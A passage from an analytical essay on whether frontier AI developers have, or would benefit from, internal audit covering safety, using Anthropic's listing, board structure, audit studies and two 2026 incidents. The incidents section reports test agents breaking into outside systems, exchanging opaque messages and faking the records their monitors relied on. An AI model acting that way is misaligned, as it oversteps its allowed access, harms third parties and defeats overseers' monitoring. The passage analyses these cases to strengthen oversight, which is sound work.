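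Malone's argument still helps here. He did not need to refute Sullivan's theory, because even if it was right, the company had no documents to support the entries. Auditors can ask the head of research for the reasons and evidence that existed when the company approved the release. They should give little weight to a justification written afterwards, like the paper Sullivan produced over a weekend. If the file shows that researchers considered a longer test and gave a reason for skipping it, the auditors can report a disagreement to the board, which can treat it as a decision to accept a risk. If the file is empty, they can report the missing documentation as a finding, whether or not the model is dangerous.

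Delaying an audit would also have different consequences at an AI developer. Sullivan needed the auditors to wait, but the false entries would still have been in the ledger if they had. A developer's executives would want the release to go ahead while the auditors were still working, and an audit could not undo any harm the release caused. Cooper had enough time to collect her evidence before the committee met. An auditor who has to warn the board before a launch may have only part of the evidence, and should say so.

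Later events may not show who was right, either. WorldCom's restatement vindicated Cooper within weeks. But if auditors object to five releases that each carry a 5% chance of serious harm, there is a 77% chance that no serious harm will follow. Executives could then call the auditors alarmist, even though every warning was justified. Directors who judge their CAE by whether disasters follow would teach the next one to keep quiet. They would do better to ask whether the company had good evidence for each release at the time, which the auditors and an outside specialist can both check.

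## Do frontier AI developers have internal audit that covers safety?

Based on public information, Schuett thought in 2024 that frontier AI developers seemed to have no internal audit function. This was probably more accurate for the start-ups than for Google DeepMind. Its parent, Alphabet, had been a listed company for two decades and almost certainly had internal auditors, though they may never have examined its AI laboratory.

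By 2026, Anthropic also had an Internal Audit team. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed people to test its accounts and the computer systems behind them. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### What Anthropic hired its auditors to do

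The law behind these jobs is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), which Congress passed in July 2002, weeks after the WorldCom scandal broke. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work. At large companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

Anthropic's job advertisement *Head of Business Controls* describes a post that covers financial processes such as recording revenue, paying suppliers and managing cash. A second advertisement, *Head of IT SOX*, covers the technology, including who can log in to a system and who may change its programs. Both people report to the Head of Internal Audit and keep the board and its audit committee informed of progress.

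Neither advertisement lists any duty concerning capability tests, safeguards or model releases. Other members of the team could have such duties, and the audit charter may cover more than these two jobs. The advertisements show that Anthropic has an internal audit function, but not whether it covers safety.

Both posts also involve designing, implementing and testing controls. An auditor who designs a revenue control and then tests it is checking their own work, which the IIA's rules on objectivity are meant to prevent. Companies about to list often accept this for a while, because few of their staff know what a SOX control should look like. But a developer that later extended internal audit to safety would need to end this practice first, because an auditor who had designed the release gate could not give the board independent assurance about it.

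Anthropic's job advertisement *Lead, Security Controls Assurance* draws the boundary more clearly. The person hired joins the security compliance team, decides what the controls on financially important systems must achieve, monitors them and advises the engineers who build them. The advertisement places the job in the second line and requires candidates to know where their monitoring ends and "Internal Audit's independent testing" begins. Anthropic therefore uses the three lines model for its financial systems and has staff who know how that model is supposed to work.

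The second-line security post pays $410,000 to $510,000 a year, while the two third-line internal audit posts pay at most $360,000 and $385,000. The difference may reflect skill, since the security post requires someone who can read code and challenge an engineer's design. But internal auditors would need the same skill to audit a capability test, and Anthropic would probably have to pay them more than these posts offer.

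### Why sound financial controls can leave safety untested

Financial and safety controls can look alike. A rule that a second engineer must approve every change works the same way for billing software and for a filter that blocks dangerous answers about biology. Financial and safety audits differ in which systems auditors select, how large a failure must be to count, and when auditors check.

Auditors select the systems that feed the accounts. Suppose a developer has 30 such systems, and engineers make 6,000 changes to them in a year. The auditors examine 25 changes and find that someone had approved each one. They learn nothing about the 400 changes engineers made to the biology filter, because it is not one of the 30 systems. But if all the changes go through the same approval tool, the auditors could test its settings once for both financial and safety purposes. Directors who want some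 assurance about safety quickly could begin by asking which tools the financial and safety systems share.

Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, often starting from a figure of about 0.5% to 1% of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal, so the lower end would be about $166 million. An agent that broke into a government server might cost its developer a few million dollars in lawyers and investigators, far below that figure.

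Timing also differs, because managers assess financial controls as they stand at the end of the financial year. If a control failed in May but worked properly by December, the company can still report that its controls are effective, because it has had time to correct the figures. A release gate that failed in May could already have let a dangerous model out, and repairing the gate in December would not undo the release.

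The law also treats accounting and safety complaints separately. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committee of a listed company must set up a channel for employees to raise accounting concerns in confidence. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53. Employees might be able to report a skipped safeguard test through this channel, but SB 53 does not put the audit committee in charge of it.

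The two kinds of work come closest in cybersecurity. The Head of IT SOX also supports the company's cybersecurity disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States. A listed company generally must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a model's weights would probably qualify as a material incident. But the rule covers threats to the company's own systems and information, so it might not apply if an agent inside the company attacked somebody else's server.

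Anthropic's prospectus may also bring safety into the auditors' work. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so the company has a financial reason to check that what it says about safety is true. In the filing, Anthropic warns of "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* counts about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning that the company might be unable to insure itself against the damages from a catastrophe.

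Some of these statements are specific enough to audit. According to Sharma, the filing describes a process in which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Internal auditors could list every model released since the filing and look for a dated analysis of each. They could not check a warning that models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", because no event could prove it false. Company lawyers, who want statements that are easy to defend, may therefore prefer vague warnings to promises that an auditor could test.

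A shared audit team is also likely to put financial controls ahead of safety. Newly listed companies usually do not have to include management's assessment of those controls until their second annual report, which for Anthropic would cover 2027. The team has to prepare for that assessment, and the sums involved are large. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the table of contractual obligations stayed blank from Anthropic's first confidential filing on 1 June until an amendment on 2 November, when it showed $895.4 billion. About $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The team would therefore have good reasons to spend 2027 on leases and revenue.

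### Who stands behind Anthropic's auditors

An internal audit team that covered safety would depend on the board, and Anthropic's filing shows who chooses the board's members. NDTV Profit and International Business Times describe the company's five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only |
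| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, with a single share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Sharma notes that one of those seats has additional approval requirements, which would leave three that the trust can fill by itself. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed the arrangement to keep trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic. This is more protection than most auditors have, since the people who choose most of the board do not gain when the share price rises.

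The auditors themselves may well have a financial interest in Anthropic's share price. The job advertisements offer to match employees' donations of shares, which suggests that auditors receive some. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most other shares are locked up for as long as 180 days. An auditor with 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the offer price, would lose $83,000 if a finding delayed a release and the price fell by 10%. Such a loss would have been much harder for the auditor to see while Anthropic was private.

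Outside shareholders can do little to defend the arrangement. According to Sharma, an investor or group can enforce the trust agreement in court only if it has held at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year. At Anthropic's valuation, a stake that size would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The trust, the founders' company and Anthropic have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

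The structure could also change. If fewer than three founders remain at their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. KSL reports that the directors would then serve three-year terms in three groups. An audit charter that relies on particular people, such as a chair who supports the auditors, might not survive this change, so the protections belong in its text.

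Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Members of the audit committee must still all be independent of management, although a newly listed company has up to a year to comply. No law requires the safety committee to be independent, so on this point the people who audit Anthropic's safety work have weaker legal protection than those who audit its accounts.

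At the time of the October filing, the safety and risk committee's two members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan comes from an industry in which regulators inspect both safety claims and the records behind them. But neither man has had a career in AI research, so they would need someone other than the head of research to tell them whether a capability test was too short.

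### Do the other developers have to have one?

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, which may be outsourced, to assess its risk management and internal controls. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it within months. The companies building the most capable models have mostly listed on Nasdaq, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and now Anthropic. A large company can hardly comply with Sarbanes-Oxley without people who test its financial controls, so the lack of a Nasdaq rule matters less for finance than for other areas auditors might examine, such as safety.

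OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but by the end of September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that the company would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times. Delaying the listing for that reason may be prudent, but it also postpones the legal duty that led Anthropic to build up its team. Companies usually begin preparing their financial controls well before they list, so OpenAI may have hired similar auditors.

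xAI has become part of SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names as its owner and which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Like Alphabet's auditors, SpaceX's would have to divide their time between an AI laboratory and much larger engineering businesses. An audit plan that ranks risks by their effect on the group's finances could easily put a rocket factory ahead of a capability test.

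The table compares the two external obligations that come closest to requiring internal audit of safety. The second is a commitment in the EU's code of practice, which companies could sign from mid-2025.

| Developer | Stock-market status | Sarbanes-Oxley duty on financial controls | Signed the EU code's safety chapter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Listed on 19 November 2026 | Yes, with a first assessment probably for 2027 | Yes |
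| OpenAI | Filed in June 2026, then held back | Not until it lists | Yes |
| Google (Alphabet) | Listed for many years | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Listed for many years | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Listed for many years | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Listed for many years | Yes | No, it declined |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Parent listed in June 2026 | Yes, with a first assessment probably for 2027 | Yes, this chapter only |

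A company subject to Sarbanes-Oxley very likely has internal auditors, but they may never have examined a model release. To find out, an outsider would start with the audit committee's charter and the company's safety framework. Charters often allow safety audits without requiring them. The annual audit plan would show whether the auditors cover safety, but companies keep it confidential. The framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi group, provides for internal audits of whether the company follows its own policy, but not of how well that policy controls the risk.

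### A certificate that requires audits, and a code that requires a report

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to govern its AI work. Anthropic states in its *Voluntary Commitments* that it has achieved the 2023 version. The standard requires internal audits at planned intervals, so any certified company has had an internal audit of its AI governance.

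This is the strongest evidence that Anthropic already does some internal auditing beyond its accounts, but it falls well short of what Schuett proposed. The standard requires auditors to be objective and impartial, but they can be compliance officers or hired consultants rather than members of a unit that answers to the board. The results go to the relevant managers. The company also decides which activities the management system covers, so a certificate may not apply to research or unreleased models. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities, so a company could assess and record its risks on schedule and still choose a threshold that is far too high.

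Commitment 8 of the EU code requires a report to the board assessing how well the company manages systemic risk. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory must document who is responsible for the assessment but can decide how to structure and staff it.

That discretion lets a company choose someone who helps make the decisions under review. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company also made that officer responsible for assurance under the code, the board would receive a report on the process from one of the two people who run it. The Head of Internal Audit has no part in the decision, but would need specialists to do the job, and the advertised posts do not include any.

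A developer that holds the certificate has promised audits, and one that has signed the code has promised a report to its board. A developer that has done both could meet the two promises with a single annual audit of its safety processes, carried out by people who answer to the audit committee. It could also meet them separately, with audits that directors never read and a board report that nobody independent has checked. The code requires companies to document who is responsible, so a regulator or director can find out which approach a developer took by asking for that person's name and last report.

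### Teams that resemble internal audit

Several groups inside AI developers already criticise safety work, and some are better equipped to do so than any internal auditor would be. To count as internal audit of safety, a group would have to examine the company's risk management and controls, take no part in the decisions it examines, and report to the board.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which criticised the company's 2025 report on sabotage risk, is similar in spirit to internal audit. By challenging its own company's safety arguments, the team does what a good second line should do. But it examines whether the argument about a model is right. An auditor would ask questions that the team could not credibly answer about itself: whether the company gives it enough time before each release, whether anyone answers its objections, and whether a critique has ever changed a decision.

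OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is further from the definition of internal audit. Under the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, this group of senior staff reviews the evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide whether to release it. The group's advice is part of the release process, whereas internal auditors would check whether the group saw complete evidence and how often the leaders rejected its advice.

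Anthropic has at times assigned the role of internal audit to its board. In 2024 it described the board as the last of its three lines, supported by the trust and outside partners, and said this would bring an independent view to important safety decisions. Critics replied that the board then consisted of two executives, an investor and one other member. Directors appointed by the trust have since become a majority, which resolves much of that complaint. The more serious problem is that the third line in the IIA's model exists to inform the board, so a board that acts as its own third line still depends on management for its information, however independent its members are.

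| Group | What it does | Place in the three lines | Why it is not internal audit of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Internal Audit team | Tests financial controls and related systems | Third | Its advertised duties do not include safety |
| Anthropic's security controls assurance | Sets requirements for controls and monitors them | Second | It helps to shape the controls |
| Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Tests models for abilities that could help attackers | First | It produces evidence that auditors would check |
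| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Criticises the company's safety arguments | Second | It judges the argument about a model rather than the company's process |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reviews evidence and advises on releases | Second | It takes part in the decision |
| Board safety committees at both companies | Oversee safety on the directors' behalf | Above the lines | They need assurance and cannot supply it to themselves |

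The embedded evaluators who began work in late 2026 are outsiders on fixed terms, so they do not fill the gap either.

Anthropic is in some ways closer to internal audit of safety than these verdicts suggest. It has a third line with access to the audit committee, a second line that understands the difference between monitoring and independent testing, and a team of researchers experienced in challenging the company's own claims. Its board could connect them by adding safety to the internal audit charter and hiring two or three auditors who can understand an evaluation. Their first engagement could be to find out what happened to every critique the stress-testing team wrote in the past year.

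## Would an internal audit function make AI development safer?

Internal audit can reduce the danger from AI models only if the auditors examine the part of the company where the flaw is, recognise the flaw and report it without softening it. The board then has to act, and the repair has to make harm less likely. Wells Fargo's auditors failed at the first step, because they never tested the branches where staff cheated customers. At Danske Bank the auditors confirmed the problem, but the bank's leaders were slow to act.

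If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, internal audit prevents about a third (0.8⁵ = 33%) of the failures it could in principle prevent. If the board instead acts on only 20% of reports, the figure drops to 8%, and even perfect auditors could raise it only to 16%. A developer with a passive board would gain more from changing the board than from hiring better auditors.

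### What studies of other companies found

No frontier AI developer is publicly known to have an internal audit function that covers safety, so the evidence comes from other industries. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) uses confidential survey answers that 617 companies gave the Institute of Internal Auditors between 2000 and 2009. Many companies answered in more than one year, so the sample has 1,398 company-year observations.

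He scored each company's internal auditors from 0 to 6, based on their experience, professional certificates and training, the size of the unit, its relationship with the audit committee, and whether the company used it to train future managers. He then checked whether the authorities had accused executives of fraud, bribery or other deliberate misconduct in that year, or the company had settled a shareholder lawsuit covering it.

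| Average | 138 observations with misconduct | 1,260 without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality score (0 to 6) | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Auditors' experience, in years | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Share of auditors with a professional certificate | 49% | 63% |
| Hours of training a year | 54 | 52 |
| Independent, by Ege's measure | 81% | 88% |

Ege adjusted for each company's size and industry, the year, and the quality of the board, audit committee and outside auditor. With these adjustments, a score 1.3 points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with about 30% lower odds of misconduct. The difference in percentage points depends on how likely misconduct was already. For a company that is average in every other respect, misconduct is half a percentage point less likely, from a base of 1.6%. Averaged over the whole sample, the difference is 2.3 points from a base of 9.9%, the figure in Ege's summary for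 the IIA.

When Ege split the score into competence and objectivity, he found that competence was associated with less misconduct but objectivity was not. This is weak evidence against rules about reporting lines, because 87% of the observations already met his measure of independence, which left little variation to study. He warns readers not to conclude that objectivity has no effect. The competence result is less secure than the one for overall quality. Ege used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction, and competence would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test.

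*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) concluded that internal auditors need both competence and independence to improve a company's financial reporting. This makes sense, because auditors must be able to recognise a flaw and free to report it. However, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a study of Malaysian companies, initially found that higher-quality internal audit went with more abnormal accruals, unusual accounting adjustments that researchers treat as a sign of unreliable accounts.

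Lin and colleagues (2011), whom Schuett cites as evidence that internal audit strengthens controls, examined the control weaknesses that 214 companies disclosed. Companies disclosed fewer serious weaknesses when their internal auditors were better educated and followed up on earlier problems. But they disclosed more when those auditors coordinated with the outside auditor, probably because together they found more. The number of disclosed weaknesses therefore depends on both how many problems auditors prevent and how many they find. An AI developer that started auditing its safety work might well report more incidents in the first year, and outsiders could mistake this for a decline in safety.

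Carcello and colleagues (2020) came closer to an experiment by comparing units of an organisation that internal auditors had examined with units they had not. Perceived risk fell more in the audited units. However, auditors usually start with the units that look riskiest, and unusually high risk ratings tend to fall over time anyway, so such a comparison has to allow for that. The study also measured only perceived risk, and passing an audit may reassure managers without reducing the actual risk.

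The main difficulty with all these studies is that well-run companies may choose both good auditors and honest executives. Suppose that half of all companies have careful leaders. Of these, 80% hire good auditors and 7% commit misconduct. Among the other half, 30% hire good auditors and 13% commit misconduct. Even if the auditors have no effect, 8.6% of companies with good auditors will commit misconduct, compared with 11.7% of the others. The rate is about a quarter lower, which is similar to the difference Ege found.

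Ege's adjustments for board quality reduce this problem, but nobody can measure how honest executives are. He also tried a statistical method that requires a factor linked to misconduct only through audit quality. He tested two such factors, average audit quality in the company's industry and a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, and neither supported his main result. He also found that companies hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors after a scandal, apparently because boards believed that better auditors would help or wanted to appear to believe it.

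The outcomes these studies measured are also far from those that worry AI safety researchers. The closest is misconduct unrelated to accounting, such as bribery. Better internal audit was associated with less of it overall, but Ege couldn't link this to competence, objectivity or any other single component. No study could directly measure the effect on rare catastrophes. If a developer without safety auditors had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and auditors cut this by 30%, researchers would need about 14,700 years of data from companies with such auditors, and as many from companies without, to detect the difference reliably. With five developers in each group, collecting the data would take almost 3,000 years.

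### What experts said in 2023

Schuett supported his proposal with a survey of expert opinion, which did not test whether internal audit works. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. They asked respondents whether AGI labs should have a team that assesses how effective the company's risk management is, is organisationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Twenty-six strongly agreed, 18 somewhat agreed, four were neutral and three disagreed.

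This 86% is less impressive given that, on average, 85% of respondents agreed with each of the survey's 50 practices. Internal audit ranked 36th, scoring 1.29 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.90 for risk assessments before deployment and 1.80 for outside audits of models. It was also easy to agree, because the survey did not ask what a company should give up to pay for an internal audit team.

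Employees of AI companies liked the idea least. The 25 surveyed gave it an average of 1.12, compared with 1.73 from academics, although they rated the full list of practices more highly than academics did. The survey did not ask for reasons. The employees may have foreseen practical problems that outsiders did not, or they may not have wanted to be audited. The gap could also be chance, since Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any single practice. They also acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew when choosing the sample.

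### Two incidents taken through the chain

In 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The invented audit plan's engagements on monitoring agents and isolating test environments would have covered the relevant controls, but real auditors might not have chosen those engagements beforehand. A plan centred on product launches would leave out tests that customers don't see. But auditors who talked to staff during planning might have found the two employees who had reportedly warned executives about poorly monitored tests.

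The auditors could have recognised this weakness without foreseeing an attack. They could have compared a list of all agents under test with a list of those the monitors covered, and reported any gap. Working out what the agents were doing would have been much harder. Auditors would probably have understood the agents' messages to one another no better than the OpenAI team that reportedly noticed them in May. But if nobody had taken responsibility for investigating the messages, the auditors could have reported that.

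The most doubtful step is whether anyone would have acted on the auditors' report. If executives had put the schedule first, as they reportedly did after the employees' warning, the auditors would have had to go to the board. There was no launch to postpone, so the directors would have had to slow down research because of a gap in monitoring.

Even a quick repair might not have prevented the attack. A monitor that relied on the records the agents had faked could have missed what they did. Better monitoring might have let staff stop the agents sooner, but it would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do or made Hugging Face's own systems more secure.

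Auditors would have had a better chance of catching the problem at Anthropic, where Claude models reached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had misconfigured. Auditors can find a wrong setting without predicting how a model will behave. They would begin by asking who has to confirm that a test environment is isolated, because the people who write the test, the people who run the computers and any outside supplier might each assume that one of the others does it.

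The auditors would then list every test environment and ask an engineer to try to contact a harmless company-owned server from inside each one. They should test every environment because, if three of 200 were misconfigured, a random sample of 25 would have a 67% chance of missing all three. Gomez and colleagues would leave this kind of system-level work to ordinary IT auditors.

The remaining steps should also be easier in this case. A manager would struggle to dispute that a supposedly sealed environment contacted an outside server, and the repair may take an afternoon. But engineers keep building new environments, so a clean result in January would not cover an environment built in March. The auditors would achieve more by recommending an automatic check before every test and later testing whether the check works.

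The incidents are not evidence that internal audit of safety fails, because neither company is known to have had it. They are also not strong evidence that it would have succeeded, because it is easy after an accident to name the audit that would have found the cause, but a plan made beforehand might have omitted it. The invented plan, for instance, left out an audit of incident escalation, which might have led someone to investigate the strange messages in May.

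### Friction and capture

Executives and senior researchers may find auditors distracting and bureaucratic, and may resist them for fear of what they will find. Schuett also accepts that audits could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods. If the board had then ordered a better assessment, the release might have been delayed by weeks or months.

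Schuett replies that such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the developer, since rushed releases can be expensive. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, its parent Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, or about $100 billion. The example applies less well to safety testing, because investors saw Bard's mistakes immediately but can't see that a test for biological risks was too short, so the developer's share price is unlikely to fall. Competition makes the problem worse, because if only the careful developers accept delays, the less careful ones get ahead.

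Most audits need not delay a release. If five audits a year each took ten hours from ten researchers, they would take 500 hours of staff time, about a quarter of one employee's year. A release would slip only when the auditors found something serious enough for the board to intervene, and the company hired them to prompt that kind of delay. Schuett expects developers to pressure auditors to rush, so directors should ask how often an audit ended early because of a launch date.

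The risk of capture by senior management is harder to address. Schuett notes that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and he recommends supplementing internal audit with outside auditors, red teams and ethics boards. He also thinks that society should not rely on developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily, and that regulation may eventually have to require it. A legal duty would make the function harder to abolish but would not keep its auditors independent. Wells Fargo's auditors grew too close to the managers they audited even though a regulator was watching them.

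The other main limitation Schuett identifies is that the benefits depend on the people a developer hires. Ege's results support this, but they also show how hard it would be to choose those people. In his main analysis, only one of the six components of his score had a statistically detectable link with less misconduct, and the link was weak. That component was professional certificates in internal auditing, accounting and fraud. A developer could fill its team with certified auditors and still have nobody who could tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability had been too easy for the model to fail, and the directors might not notice that this expertise was missing.

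### False comfort

An audit can also do harm by reassuring people who ought to worry. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He described how auditing spread through British public life and argued that it is often a ritual that provides comfort rather than knowledge. Organisations may keep the audit separate from their real work, so that only the paperwork changes. An AI developer that did this would have perfect records for every release but never refuse one. Organisations may also reshape their work around whatever auditors can check. Researchers at an AI developer would then run tests that are easy to document instead of tests that might surprise them.

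Whether false comfort outweighs the benefit of an audit depends on how much of the directors' own scrutiny the audit replaces. Suppose that 10% of a developer's releases rest on a seriously flawed safety test, and that directors who ask sceptical questions catch half of these flaws. Without auditors, 5% of releases go ahead with an undetected flaw. If auditors catch 60% of the flaws but the directors feel reassured and stop asking questions, the figure falls to 4%. If the auditors catch only 40%, it rises to 6%, and the company would have been safer without them. If the directors keep asking questions and catch half of what these weaker auditors miss, the figure falls to 3%.

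The danger is greatest when the auditors are poor and the board trusts them completely. Auditors can reduce it by stating in every report what they did not test, and by never giving an overall opinion that the company is safe. Directors can help by asking harder questions about the tests themselves when the testing process gets a clean audit. Public announcements are riskier, because a company that says it has "independent internal auditors" gains credibility with people who will never read the reports. Outsiders should give little weight to the existence of an audit function until they know which safety work it has examined.

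### Could the same people do more good elsewhere?

People who can audit a dangerous-capability test can also design one, so a small developer that moves evaluators into internal audit will run fewer tests, though it will know more about the quality of those it runs. It might do better to leave its evaluators where they are and invite an outside evaluator to check their work. A developer this small may not even have a second line, and a colleague who challenges each test result before a release will probably prevent more mistakes than an auditor who reviews the process once a year.

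The case for hiring auditors instead of more evaluators gets stronger as the safety staff grows. If a company has a hundred evaluators, the tests done by the last two add little, but possibly nobody has checked whether executives read the results or whether staff installed the safeguards that the results showed were needed. An auditor who discovers that the company ignores its evaluators can make the work of all hundred more useful.

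Internal audit would also compete with safety teams for fewer staff than it appears. Checking Anthropic's test environments would have taken an IT auditor and an engineer a few weeks, and checking OpenAI's monitoring coverage would have taken about the same. Neither check requires the researchers whom safety teams are trying to hire. A developer could start with such audits without reassigning its evaluators, and bring in specialists only when it wants to audit the capability tests.
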